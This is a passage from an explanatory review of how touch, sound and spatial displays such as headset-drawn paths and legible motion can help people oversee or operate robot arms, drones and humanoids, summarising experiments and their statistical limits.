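It is unclear how well the idea would transfer to a vision-language-action model. The formula works because the command is proportional to the distance from a single target. A model such as π0.5 has no constant K that an overseer could learn. An arm reaching for the blue box may also issue almost the same commands as one reaching for the box beside it until the last few centimetres. Participants also gave one machine their full attention, and someone overseeing 20 machines could not hold a handle for each.

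However, a single handle can convey some information about a whole group. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025), 20 operators steered simulated groups of drones with a handle that pushed back in proportion to the forces keeping the drones in contact with each other. When operators piloted one leading drone, the feedback helped them finish faster. When they pulled several drones along by a virtual anchor point, they rated the system as more effective with the feedback but were not significantly faster.

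### Coded touch and imitated touch

Many touch displays for operators imitate what the robot touches. If the gripper squeezes harder, a pad presses harder on the operator's fingertip. Huang and colleagues tested an alternative they call semantic haptics, in which software interprets the robot's sensor readings and sends one of two coded messages. A "confirmation" means a step has succeeded, such as gripping an object securely, and an "exception" means something is about to go wrong.

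Their participants were operators who wore virtual-reality headsets and controlled simulated grippers by moving their hands. The task was to carry slippery, fragile cubes from one box to another. The software adds up the forces F at the gripper's two fingertips. Above one threshold, it sends the confirmation. Above a higher threshold T, it sends a warning with intensity

I = (F − T) / (F_max − T)

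capped at 1. A separate detector, used in the two-handed task below, counts the points of contact between a gripper and a container, and sends a warning when the number drops, because that means the container is slipping.

To choose the code, the team had 12 people try every combination of air pressure and vibration on the wrist. The choice made no significant difference to how many cubes people moved, dropped or broke, but they did have preferences. The favourite used a steady squeeze to signal a secure grip and vibration as the warning, with pulses that sped up from 2 to 20 a second as the cube came closer to breaking. Its average rank was 1.33 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), compared with 3.42 for using vibration for both messages. Participants said the squeeze felt like holding something and the vibration felt like an alarm. Some air-pressure warnings were delayed until after the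 cube had broken.

The team then compared this code with three alternatives: no feedback, coloured highlights on the gripper, and imitated touch, in which pads pressed on the thumb and index finger in proportion to the grip force. Twelve new participants did the task with one hand. The type of feedback had no significant effect on the number of cubes they moved, dropped or broke. Average grip force was about 11% lower with imitated touch than with no feedback, and about 8% lower with the highlights, but the code did not significantly reduce it. Participants rated imitated touch as more realistic than the code and ranked it slightly higher (1.50 against 1.92), though the difference in rank was not significant.

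In the final study, 20 people used both hands. The left gripper held a container that slipped every 10 to 15 seconds even with a good grip, while the right gripper put cubes into it. The coded messages now had the best average on most measures:

| | No feedback | Highlights | Imitated touch | Coded touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the robot's state (higher is better) | 2.25 | – | 3.25 | 4.15 |
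| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.35 | 1.50 |
| Cubes broken | 10.70 | – | 10.35 | 7.40 |
| Containers dropped | – | – | 5.80 | 3.35 |

(A dash marks a figure that Huang and colleagues give only in a chart.)

These results are firmer for the ratings than for task performance. Participants' awareness of the robot's state was significantly higher with coded touch than with imitated touch. They also rated coded touch as less physically demanding than imitated touch (4.35 against 5.45) and as requiring less effort than the highlights (5.25 against 6.25). Neither overall workload nor the number of cubes moved differed significantly. The type of feedback had a significant overall effect on broken cubes and dropped containers, but no difference between any two types remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Coded touch may well have reduced errors, but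 the study was too small or its participants too varied to confirm it.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the one-gripper and two-gripper results to attention. With one gripper, the operator can see everything that matters, and hand speed limits how many cubes they can move. Wrist signals distracted some people from their fingers. With two grippers, operators watched the right one and didn't monitor the container. They missed the coloured highlights because they were looking elsewhere, and after a while they stopped noticing the constant pressure on their fingertips. They still noticed a sudden vibration on the left wrist, but it could also cause mistakes. One participant said, "sometimes I break the cube because the cup starts vibrating."

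This explanation is plausible, but the coded display used a slip detector. The fingertip pads that imitated touch conveyed only grip force, which does not show whether a container is sliding. Part of the coded display's advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than the coding. The comparison with the highlights is fairer because they conveyed the same messages by sight. Twelve of the 20 participants had also taken part in the study that selected the code, so they had more practice with it.

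Imitated touch helps more when the operator can't see the point of contact. Kota and colleagues used a device that pressed 32 tiny domes against the operator's fingertip to reproduce the pattern of contact on a robot's finger. Twelve people used it to press one of two hidden buttons, 1 cm apart. With the full pattern, they overshot less and reversed direction less often than with a uniform signal, a two-zone signal or no signal. They weren't significantly faster than with the uniform signal, however. Ten people then rolled a hidden peg back and forth, and they were fastest with the full pattern. A π0.5 model trained on demonstrations recorded with the full pattern succeeded more often than one trained on demonstrations without it.

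Those operators needed the detail to decide how to move their own finger next. An overseer makes no such movement and is usually like the person who has stopped watching the container. That favours coded touch for oversight, if the code is reliable. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the software had the exact force that would break a cube. A real warehouse arm would have to estimate this for shampoo, toys and rice, and with a wrong estimate the overseer would feel a squeeze indicating a safe grip just before a carton collapsed.

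People also differ in which code they can use. Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer*, treat this as a problem in information theory. If θ is the fact to convey and s is the signal, the information that gets through is

I(θ; s) = H(s) − H(s | θ)

H(s) grows with the number of different signals the display can produce. H(s | θ) grows with the wearer's confusion about which signal goes with which fact, so a display with more signals is worse if the wearer mixes them up.

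Thirteen people wore inflatable rings on their fingers and guided a robot arm by hand towards a target that only the rings indicated. Each display combined two types of signal, chosen from pressure, pulse frequency and the area of skin pressed. An algorithm ranked the combinations for each person, using their stated preferences and the number of available levels. Pressure with area came first for nine of the thirteen. In one task, people made smaller errors with their top-ranked display than with either alternative. In the other, the top-ranked display significantly beat only the lowest-ranked one. The ranking didn't always match what people said they liked, so letting overseers pick their favourite signal may not give the best results.

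These displays could also convey little information. Pressure had four levels and area had three, giving 12 combinations, but the target in one task could be in any of 16 squares, so some errors were probably unavoidable however well the wearer understood the code.

### Displays on the robot's arm

People who teach a robot by pushing its arm through a task already have their hands on it. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues wrapped an inflatable sleeve around the arm so that teachers could feel how uncertain the robot was. The sleeve's pressure rose from 1 psi at 0% uncertainty to 3 psi at 100%.

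To make the robot uncertain, the team trained it on demonstrations missing either the first or the last part of the task. Ten people then guided the arm through the whole task, felt for the part where the sleeve inflated, and taught only that part again. For comparison, they did the same with the uncertainty shown as a percentage on a monitor, and with the inflatable display lying flat on the table. With the sleeve on the arm, people spent less time teaching than with either alternative, and the robot's uncertainty fell further afterwards.

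The sleeve was not significantly better than the monitor at helping people find the uncertain part. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2021) suggest that the sleeve's advantage came from uninterrupted movement. People using the monitor kept pausing to look up, so the robot learned from demonstrations full of stops. Overseers give no demonstrations, so they would not get this benefit. One participant asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" The question suggests that people, including overseers, may discount a signal that contradicts their expectations of the machine.

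With a single pressure signal, an overseer can feel that the robot is uncertain, but not what it is uncertain about. The 2022 experiments added a version with three separate pressures, one for each feature of a mock welding task: the tool's height, its angle and its distance from the table's edge. The team either placed each signal at a different point along the arm or put all three together at every point. In a bench test with ten people, spreading the signals out gave slightly higher accuracy (96% against 93%) but took longer (15 seconds against 12). But when 12 people used the displays to teach a real robot arm, they gave better demonstrations with all three signals together, because the spread-out version made them keep moving their hands to find the right signal. Eight of the 12 liked the combined version best, four chose the monitor, and none chose the spread-out version.

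Twelve seconds is a long time to identify one signal out of three, and longer than Plus One's average round trip for a request for help. A teacher can take that long to feel for the signal while the arm waits, but an overseer watching an arm swing towards the belt would not have time to.

### A wristband that asks for help

Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, tested conditions closer to those of oversight. Ten people shared control of a robot arm through a joystick while playing a computer game on a screen at right angles to the arm, so they couldn't watch both. The robot had a list of possible goals, such as different places on a shelf for a coffee cup, and inferred the right one from the person's corrections. When the robot needed help, a wristband squeezed and vibrated in a pattern that suggested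 which way to push the joystick.

The rule for when to ask compares the robot's planned action with the best action for each goal:

C = Σ b(g) · [Q_g(a_g) − Q_g(a_r)]

Here b(g) is the probability the robot assigns to goal g, Q_g scores how well an action serves that goal, a_g is the best action for it, and a_r is the action the robot would take by itself. The wristband activates when C exceeds a threshold, so the robot requests input when the choice of goal affects how it should move, rather than whenever it is unsure. If the robot is undecided between two shelves but still far from both, the same movement serves either goal and C is small. As it gets closer, the two paths separate, any compromise between them serves the goals less well, and C rises.

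People scored higher in the game with the wristband than without it, even when the alternative was a text alert that appeared on the game screen at the same critical moments. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation for their two-handed result, since in both cases people noticed a signal on the wrist while their eyes were busy. People spent the least time on the joystick when they had both the wristband and a headset display of the goals the robot was considering. This suggests that a touch signal works well for getting a person's attention, but that the person needs another source to find out what is wrong.

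The participants were still operators, although they could leave the arm alone until the wristband prompted them. A greater limitation for oversight is that C depends on the robot's own probabilities. If the robot assigns 99% probability to the wrong shelf, its planned action is almost ideal for that shelf, and the formula multiplies the penalty for missing the right one by at most 0.01. C therefore stays low, and the wristband stays still while the arm puts the cup in the wrong place. The inflatable sleeve has the same weakness.

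## Can an overseer hear what the machine is doing?

The wristband in the experiment by Mullen and colleagues got people's attention while they were looking at a game. Sound can do the same, and the listener doesn't have to wear anything. Plus One's crew chiefs already rely on a beep to know when a robot needs help. Researchers have tried to make sound convey more, such as how far a drone has drifted, whether a robot is stuck, or which of its fingers is touching a box. With a continuous sound, military personnel overseeing simulated drones reacted faster to one kind of fault but slower to another. Most of the other listeners in these studies were operators or members of the public.

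### From a number to a sound

Sonification turns data into non-speech sound by a fixed rule. The usual method ties a variable to one property of the sound, such as its pitch, loudness, rhythm or timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note). *A Systematic Review of Mapping Strategies for the Sonification of Physical Quantities* (Dubus and Bresin, 2013) collected 495 of these mappings from 179 publications. Designers used pitch far more than any other property, and used a sound's position almost only for data about movement.

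A hospital pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat, at a pitch that follows the oxygen level in the patient's blood, so an anaesthetist can monitor both while looking at something else.

Sound suits alerts because it reaches people wherever they are looking and the ear picks up sudden changes quickly. But a beep is gone once it has played, so someone who misses it can't go back to it as they could to a number on a screen. One sound can also drown out another (masking). Spoken reports of a robot's goal, which a later section covers, can convey more but take longer to hear.

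### A tone for the leaking suction cup

A tone could convey the warehouse arm's vacuum pressure, as the squeezing wristband would. Suppose that a good seal holds at 60 kilopascals (kPa) of suction and that the carton falls at 20 kPa. If v is the current suction, then

d = (60 − v) / 40

is 0 for a good seal and 1 when the carton drops. A continuous tone could have the frequency

f = 440 × 2^(−d) Hz

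People hear pitch in ratios, so with this formula equal losses of suction sound like equal steps down.

| Suction | d | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kPa | 0 | 440 Hz |
| 50 kPa | 0.25 | 370 Hz |
| 40 kPa | 0.5 | 311 Hz |
| 20 kPa | 1 | 220 Hz |

The tone has a range of one octave, or 12 semitones (the steps between neighbouring piano keys). If the cup loses 10 kPa a second, the tone falls by three semitones a second and the carton drops after four seconds. At 1 kPa a second, the tone falls by a semitone about every three seconds and the carton drops after 40 seconds. Plus One's ten-second round trip is fast enough for the slow leak but not the fast one, and the overseer can hear which it is without reading a gauge.

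A designer might prefer a sound that changes in a few fixed steps to one that changes continuously. *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG* describes such a display for heart signals, which uses five levels to reduce the variation listeners have to deal with. Trainee rescue personnel learned it quickly.

Twenty arms with a tone each would be too much to listen to, so the software could play only the tone for the worst seal and highlight that arm on the screen. Playing nothing while every seal holds would be less tiring, but the overseer couldn't tell that silence from a broken speaker. The tone also depends only on the seal, so it stays at 440 Hz if an arm picks up the wrong box with a perfect seal.

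### Overseers of simulated drones

Donmez, Cummings and Graham (2009), in *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested a similar idea on overseers. Thirty-nine US military personnel supervised one simulated drone in one session and four in another. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. Participants approved attacks on targets, watched for drones that drifted off course or ran late, and listened for a code word in radio chatter.

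Twenty participants heard a continuous sound, like the wind in an open car, that grew more intense as a drone drifted off course. When there were four drones, the sound tracked the one furthest off course. The other 19 participants heard a single beep when a drone left its course. Participants who heard the continuous sound corrected the course 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner on average, and the benefit did not depend on the number of drones.

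The beep was a weak alternative to the continuous sound. It lasted about eight milliseconds, and two-thirds of the people who had beeps for either fault found them hard to pick out from background noise. However, Donmez and colleagues had copied the beeps from real Army control stations, so the comparison was realistic. The continuous sound also began to change before the drone had fully left its line, which gave listeners an earlier warning. This is a real advantage of a continuous signal, but a beep set to an earlier threshold might have provided some of it.

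With four drones, however, people who heard the wind sound took longer to respond to late arrivals than people who heard the course beep. Responses were slowest when the lateness alert was a short beep, which the wind sound probably masked. A continuous chord for lateness, which changed only once a drone was due to be late, had no measurable benefit. Some participants also thought the continuous sounds could become tiring. An overseer could probably use one continuous sound for the most urgent gradual fault, but adding a second might cancel the benefit.

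### Familiar sounds and conventional ones

Designers disagree about whether to use sounds that people associate with the thing being measured or simple rules such as "higher means more". *The Ballad of the Bots* (Simmons, Bremner and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. Fifty people in virtual reality worked with a simulated team of semi-autonomous robots surveying a chamber in a nuclear facility, a role somewhere between operator and overseer. One set of sounds drew on metaphors from the setting and from everyday life, while the other used mappings common in sonification research.

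The conventional sounds did better on predictability and mental workload. But participants commented that the metaphorical sounds were more intuitive, and easier to locate and tell apart when several played at once. That matters for a team of robots, since more than one may signal at the same time.

Simmons and colleagues measured how accurately people recognised levels in a separate online listening test. They did not record task performance in virtual reality, so the study can't show whether either set helped anyone run the robots better.

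An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers seems to conflict with this result. *The impact of data sonification in virtual reality robot teleoperation* (Bremner, Mitchell and McIntosh, 2022) gave operators of a simulated robot arm either literal, well-established sounds or abstract ones. The familiar sounds reduced workload, while the abstract ones increased it and were more stressful. The two results may be compatible, because a conventional mapping can also be familiar. People may find a sound easier to use if they can guess the rule behind it.

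### A robot's guess about a passer-by

The sounds in those experiments were mostly about the robot's surroundings or its task. In *Hearing the Robot's Mind*, Arreghini, Paolillo and colleagues (2024) instead turned a robot's belief into sound. Their small robot offered chocolates to visitors in a public building. A classifier used each person's posture, movement and gaze to estimate p, the probability that they would interact with the robot. When p exceeded 0.85, the robot turned and held out the box.

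Volume and pitch rose with p. If p fell, the sound wavered 20 times a second, which the team meant to signal disappointment. The robot was silent when it detected nobody and hummed quietly when it detected someone who seemed uninterested. A listener could therefore tell whether the robot had failed to detect a person or had judged them uninterested. The sound rose before the arm moved, so it could also warn an overseer that the robot was about to act.

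The team measured only opinions. Ten people tried the robot with and without sound, and rated how well it communicated its state at 4.5 out of 5 with sound and 3.7 without. Another 26 watched a video. Both groups found the sounds helpful but unpleasant, rating their pleasantness at 2.4 and 2.2 on average. One person compared the robot to "a cornered animal". Nobody had to estimate p from the sound, so the ratings show only that people felt they understood the robot. The listeners were also members of the public, whereas overseers would have to put up with the sound for a whole shift.

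### Sounds learned from listeners

In *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration*, Roy, Croft and Kulić (2024) did test understanding. They used an algorithm to find sounds for three states: stuck, progressing and accomplished. The algorithm chose from 27 sounds, which combined three tempos, three numbers of beeps per loop and three pitch bends (falling, level or rising).

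In each round, the listener heard a sound, named the state they thought it stood for, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The confidence rating became the sound's reward, positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. The algorithm then played the sound a with the highest value of

Q(a) + z√(2 log t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the sound's average reward so far, N(a) is how often it has played, t is the number of rounds and z is a constant, here 0.5. The second term is large for sounds that the listener has rarely heard, so the algorithm keeps trying alternatives instead of settling on the first one that works.

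The 24 participants identified the states significantly more often afterwards. Roy and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer rose about fivefold. The improvement carried over to a second robot with a different "voice" that the algorithm hadn't used. Starting from sounds that people had suggested in earlier research cut the average number of rounds from about 40 to about 17. Pitch bend mattered most. People tended to associate a falling pitch with being stuck and a rising one with success, which supports using a falling tone for the suction leak.

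Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since no group spent the same time listening to fixed sounds. Participants also looked at pictures of robots and could replay each sound as often as they liked, while an overseer of a moving arm could not replay its sounds. An arm that put the wrong box on the belt and did not detect the mistake would still play the sound for "accomplished".

### Vibration against sound

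Graves, Kong and colleagues compared sound directly with touch in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (October 2026). Thirty-two operators, most of them new to robots, worked in pairs to lift a plastic crate, turn it over and put it back. Each operator steered a humanoid with their own arm and hand movements. A curtain hid the robots, so the operators saw the scene only through a headset.

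Sensors in the robots' hands registered contact at four levels. In the vibration condition, a glove buzzed on the operator's matching finger whenever the level changed. In the sound condition, a short bell note played from the headset's open speakers. Its basic pitch depended on the part of the hand:

f(n) = 130.81 × 2^(7n/12) Hz

with n running from 0 for the palm to 5 for the little finger. Firmer contact made the note louder and, at some levels, raised it by one or two octaves.

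Pitch therefore had to convey both the finger and the contact level. A light touch played at 294 Hz for the index finger and 440 Hz for the middle finger, while a medium touch by the thumb fell between them at 392 Hz. Timbre and direction also varied by finger, which could have helped a trained listener. But each robot produced more than 70 increases in contact level a minute, so an operator had less than a second on average to decode each note while steering.

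| | Video only | Video and sound | Video and vibration | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators ranking it most effective | 5 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.62 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 2.41 |
| Median completion time | 55.6 s | 64.9 s | 57.6 s | 62.5 s |
| Failed attempts, out of 32 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 39.1 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.4 |

All 32 operators ranked video with vibration above video with sound. One said the notes "felt more like background music than anything else". On a scale from 0 to 10 for how easily they could tell what a cue meant, the operators rated vibration 6.4 and sound 3.0. For how easily they could tell which finger it referred to, they rated vibration 7.5 and sound 4.2.

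The objective results don't confirm these preferences. Graves and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time, failures or workload. Median completion time was longest with sound, and vibration was no faster than video alone. Each person's top-ranked display beat their bottom-ranked one in only 19 of 32 cases, not much more than the 16 expected by chance.

The results also don't show that the displays are equally good. The estimated effect of adding sound to video ranged from 9% faster to 48% slower, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 45% or more. Practice had a larger effect than any display. Times on the harder half of the task fell by about 19% from one block of trials to the next. Partners could also talk to each other, which may have made the contact signals less necessary. Graves and colleagues point out that sound changed workload and stress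 but not task outcomes in Bremner and colleagues' 2022 experiment, too.

### Sound itself, or the mappings?

Sound worked as well as vibration when listeners didn't have to learn what each sound meant. *Beyond Visual and Force Feedback* (Ohno, Nagano and Yokokohji, 2026) describes a test using recordings of a robot plugging in a connector, which clicks when it is fully in. Ten people watched the recordings on video, felt the recorded forces through a handle, and judged whether the connector had clicked in. They weren't steering the robot, so their position was close to an overseer's.

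Adding either the recorded sound or the recorded vibration made the participants' judgements significantly more accurate. There was no significant difference between the two, although ten people are too few to rule out a modest one. Both also increased mental workload. The participants wore earphones under noise-cancelling headphones, whereas people in the humanoid experiment had to hear the notes over the background noise in the room.

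Most faults don't make a distinctive noise, but a designer can add one. In *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025) asked 83 volunteers to identify medical alarms while doing a memory task on a screen. Some heard short melodies based on older hospital alarms, while others heard sounds related to the problem, such as breathing for a respiratory alarm or a power saw failing to start for a technical fault. People who heard the realistic sounds identified more alarms correctly and responded in about 2.9 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 seconds for the melodies. They did no worse on the memory task. Edworthy isn't neutral, since she led the research behind the 2020 update to the international alarm standard, which now recommends such sounds, but the result agrees with several earlier studies.

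The poor ratings in the humanoid experiment therefore probably come more from the mapping than from sound itself. Graves and colleagues limit their conclusion to the one design they tested. For the warehouse arm, a hiss of escaping air might be a better alarm than a falling tone because a new crew chief could guess what it meant, but the tone would be better for judging how fast the leak was growing.

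Even with a better mapping, masking and annoyance would limit how many sounds one person can monitor, and sound would need some extra code to identify its source. The glove identified a finger simply by buzzing on it. In the drone experiment, neither the beeps nor the continuous sounds indicated which of the four drones was in trouble, so the overseer had to find it on the screen.

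## Does it help to show the machine's state in space?

In the drone experiment, a mark drawn on the drone in trouble would have saved the overseers from searching the screen. Spatial feedback is any signal whose position or direction shows where in the machine's surroundings it applies, such as an outline around the item an arm is about to grasp, or a buzz on the side of the person's body that faces an obstacle. In an experiment at Brown University, people checking a robot arm's planned path for collisions were faster and more accurate when a headset showed the path in the room than when a monitor showed it. Most of the other evidence comes from operators, people working beside a robot, or tests without a robot.

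### What position saves

Suppose the warehouse arm has selected the wrong box, and the overseer's screen reads "target: item 14". The overseer has to find item 14 in the picture before comparing it with the instruction. With an outline around the box, the overseer only has to make the comparison and has no code to learn. In the finger-ring task, the rings had too few signals to distinguish all 16 squares, but a dot on a picture of the grid would have done so.

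Showing the machine's state in space works only for facts that have a location. Paths, targets, obstacles and the edges of a camera's view are good candidates. A leaking suction cup is a weaker one, because the overseer mainly needs to know how fast it is leaking, and a falling tone conveys that well. The software also needs the fact in usable form. It can draw a path from the motor commands, but it can't mark the goal of a vision-language-action model until someone has worked out what that goal is.

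### How a drawing gets into the right place

Robot software usually stores a path as a list of points measured from the robot's base. To draw the path on video, it converts each point to the camera's coordinates (X to the side, Y down, Z away from the lens) and projects it onto the picture:

u = fX/Z + u₀, v = fY/Z + v₀

Here u and v are the pixel's column and row, f is the focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. Dividing by Z discards depth. A point twice as far away and twice as far from the camera's axis, in the same direction, lands on the same pixel, so the line on the screen can look the same whether the arm will pass in front of a carton or hit it.

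A headset avoids this by drawing the path separately for each eye, which gives the wearer a sense of depth. But it needs to know where the robot is relative to the wearer:

p_headset = R·p_robot + t

where R is a rotation and t a shift. Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed 175 papers and describe the usual ways to find R and t. Printed markers are cheap and portable, while motion-capture cameras are precise but expensive and fixed in place. Software can also match 3D scans taken from the two viewpoints, or track how the robot and the wearer have moved since a known start. Projectors make headsets unnecessary by shining the drawing onto a floor or table, but the image is flat, bright light washes it out, and anything in the beam blocks it.

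### Drawing the planned path

In an early study, *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018), participants strung beads at six workstations in a room they shared with a flying drone (University of Colorado Boulder, *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration*, 2018). They had eight minutes to finish as many strings as possible, but had to stop and move to another station whenever the drone approached.

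*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* tested four headset designs for showing a drone's intended movement. According to Wei's presentation of the paper, 60 participants were split evenly among the four designs and a headset that drew nothing. An arrow, a virtual eye, and a set of lines and waypoints called NavPoints each significantly improved how efficiently participants did their own work. NavPoints, which VRRoom's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* describes as connecting the drone to its upcoming destinations in order, conveyed the drone's intended movement most clearly. Participants only had to keep out of the drone's way, not steer or oversee it, so the experiment doesn't show whether drawing a drone's path helps people notice when the path is bad.

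Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*. Their 32 participants watched for errors and did not steer the robot arm. Each participant saw 14 movements of the arm over a table of blocks and had to label each movement as colliding or not. Half of the movements would hit a block.

The researchers first tried animating the planned movement, but people had to watch the loop several times. Drawing only the gripper's path would have left out the elbow, which can also hit things. The researchers settled on a trail of virtual arms, shaded from light to dark to show the direction of travel. Participants saw this trail either through a headset, over the real table, or on a monitor, over a 3D scan of the table that they could rotate with a mouse. In both cases the real arm stayed still.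 For comparison, participants also watched the real arm move without either display and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

| | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per path | – | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |

Sensitivity combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

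d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Calling every path a collision would leave d′ at about zero, so the higher figure for the headset means that people distinguished good paths from bad ones better, rather than becoming more cautious.

Participants were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or no display, and faster than with the monitor. They were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display. Everyone did the task without a display first, so practice may account for part of the headset's advantage over no display. The order of the monitor and headset varied between participants, which makes that comparison more reliable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drawing the path in place, because headset users also saw the real blocks instead of a scan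 and changed their viewpoint by walking instead of using a mouse. Many people found the mouse cumbersome.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one path in four. They were also in the same room as the arm, unlike a crew chief in another city.

### A live model of the scene

A remote overseer could instead look at a three-dimensional model. A depth camera measures the depth Z at every pixel, so software can reverse the projection, using X = (u − u₀)Z/f and Y = (v − v₀)Z/f, and turn the picture into a cloud of coloured points. The overseer can then view the bin from the side and see how far the gripper is from the carton.

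A point cloud from one camera contains only the surfaces that faced it. If the gripper hides a carton from the camera, rotating the view reveals a gap where the carton should be. A second camera could fill that gap, which better graphics could only disguise. Rosen and colleagues tested a monitor display that used a scan from a single depth sensor. It performed poorly, which suggests that a 3D model on a flat screen doesn't automatically help people judge depth.

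The model can also provide spatial context for other information. *Flying Frustum* describes a prototype that places a drone's video on a 3D-printed model of the terrain, at the position and angle from which the drone is filming. Its designers suggest this could help one person handle more drones, but they do not test the idea.

### Showing what the robot can see

People often assume that a robot's field of view is as wide as their own, which spans more than 180 degrees. Pepper, a humanoid robot with large eyes, has a horizontal field of view of 54.4 degrees. The width of the strip it can see at distance d is

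w = 2d·tan(54.4°/2)

or about 1.03 metres at a distance of one metre.

In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of using a headset to show people the limits of what a robot can see. The 41 participants assembled a model aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of a Pepper robot. For each item, they decided whether the robot could see it and should hand it over, or whether they should fetch it themselves. They didn't steer the robot, but an overseer might also have to judge what a robot can see.

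| Display | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s |

People were most accurate with blocks on the table because these marked the boundary where people needed it. With blocks beside the eyes, people still had to imagine where the lines of sight would meet the table. Accuracy improved, but none of the displays significantly changed how long people took compared with no display. People were faster with the panels than with the blocks on the table, perhaps because the panels visibly connected the boundary to the robot's eyes.

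These percentages rest on few judgements. Each person made one judgement per display and saw only one of the last two displays, so 95% is 19 people out of 20 and 81% is 17 out of 21. The follow-up tests compared each display with guessing, not with the other displays. Participants always saw the last two displays after the others, though the researchers never told them whether their judgements were right.

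Unlike a drawn path, a field-of-view display can mark where the robot has no information. Blocks on the table can warn an overseer not to rely on the robot to notice a hand or a fallen carton outside its view.

The University of Colorado Boulder reports that in a second experiment, operators steering a drone to photograph targets on a wall took more accurate pictures and crashed less often when a headset showed them what the drone's camera could see.

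### Motion that reveals its goal

A robot's movement can also serve as the display. Rosen and colleagues use the term "legibility", from earlier work by Anca Dragan and others, for how easily people can infer a robot's goal from the way it moves. An arm that takes the shortest route to a blue box may seem, for most of the way, to be heading for the box next to it. Its goal is easier to infer if it swings out early towards the correct side.

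Designers can model the observer as someone who expects robots to be efficient:

P(goal g | path so far) ∝ exp(−k · detour(g))

The detour is the distance travelled, plus the remaining distance to g, minus the direct distance from the start to g. The constant k sets how strongly the observer expects short routes. A planner can then search for a path that makes the true goal probable early without adding much length.

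Suppose two boxes are 60 cm ahead of the gripper, one 10 cm to the left and the blue one 10 cm to the right. Halfway along the straight route to the blue box, the gripper is 5 cm to the right, and going to the other box through that point would be 3.1 cm longer than going straight there. If the gripper instead moves 10 cm to the right by the halfway point, the detour to the other box is 6.1 cm longer than the detour to the blue box. With k = 0.3 per centimetre, this raises the observer's halfway confidence that the gripper is heading for the blue box from 72% to 86%, and makes the whole route only 0.8 cm longer.

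Legible motion, in which a robot exaggerates its movements to reveal its goal, requires no headset, and the signal can't drift out of alignment. It would also expose a wrong goal, because an arm that had selected the wrong box would swing towards it early enough for someone to object. But Walker and colleagues' 2022 survey points out that clutter may leave a robot no room for a more expressive path. Legible motion also conveys little about a complicated path beyond its goal, and the planner needs an explicit goal to exaggerate, which a vision-language-action model lacks. Developers might try training such a model on demonstrations that exaggerate each reach, though it could copy the style and still choose the wrong box.

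### From a drawn path to a spoken sentence

When a robot is about to touch someone, that person may need to know how hard it will press or whether to open their mouth. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) describes software that draws the robot's planned movement and then explains it in words. The software splits the movement wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact force starts or stops, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds. It draws each part on the robot's camera image, with a red square at the start, a blue one at the end, brighter green for faster movement, and a line that shifts from cyan to purple as force increases. A vision-language model interprets the drawing, and a second model writes one sentence per part, which the person hears without seeing the drawing.

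Sixteen people tried this while robots fed them, wiped an arm with a dry cloth and pretended to shave it. The participants were the people being helped, not overseers or operators. Each sentence began before the movement it described. On seven-point scales, participants rated their understanding of the robot and their ability to predict its next action higher than with silence or with scripted lines of the form "I'm moving towards your [body part]".

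The gain was in ratings only, since nobody was tested on predicting a movement. The team separately checked the sentences with a language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. CoRI's sentences scored 0.95 out of 1 against a written description of each planned movement, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 for the scripted lines. CoRI's sentences were therefore seldom false about the plan, but the check doesn't show that listeners understood them. Speech also suits this setting unusually well, because people can easily locate their own forearm, whereas an overseer would have to search for "the box behind the toys".

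### Direction on the skin

A belt or jacket of small motors can indicate direction by vibrating on the matching side of the body. In *Coding visuo-spatial information in a vibrotactile belt*, Feldmann, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 16-motor belt on sixteen people, who felt vibrations from eight directions and clicked on a circle to show where each came from. The average error was 0.35 degrees because errors to either side cancelled out, but individual answers varied by about 6 degrees (one standard deviation) at the front and back, and 14 degrees at the sides. Using several neighbouring motors was no better than using one.

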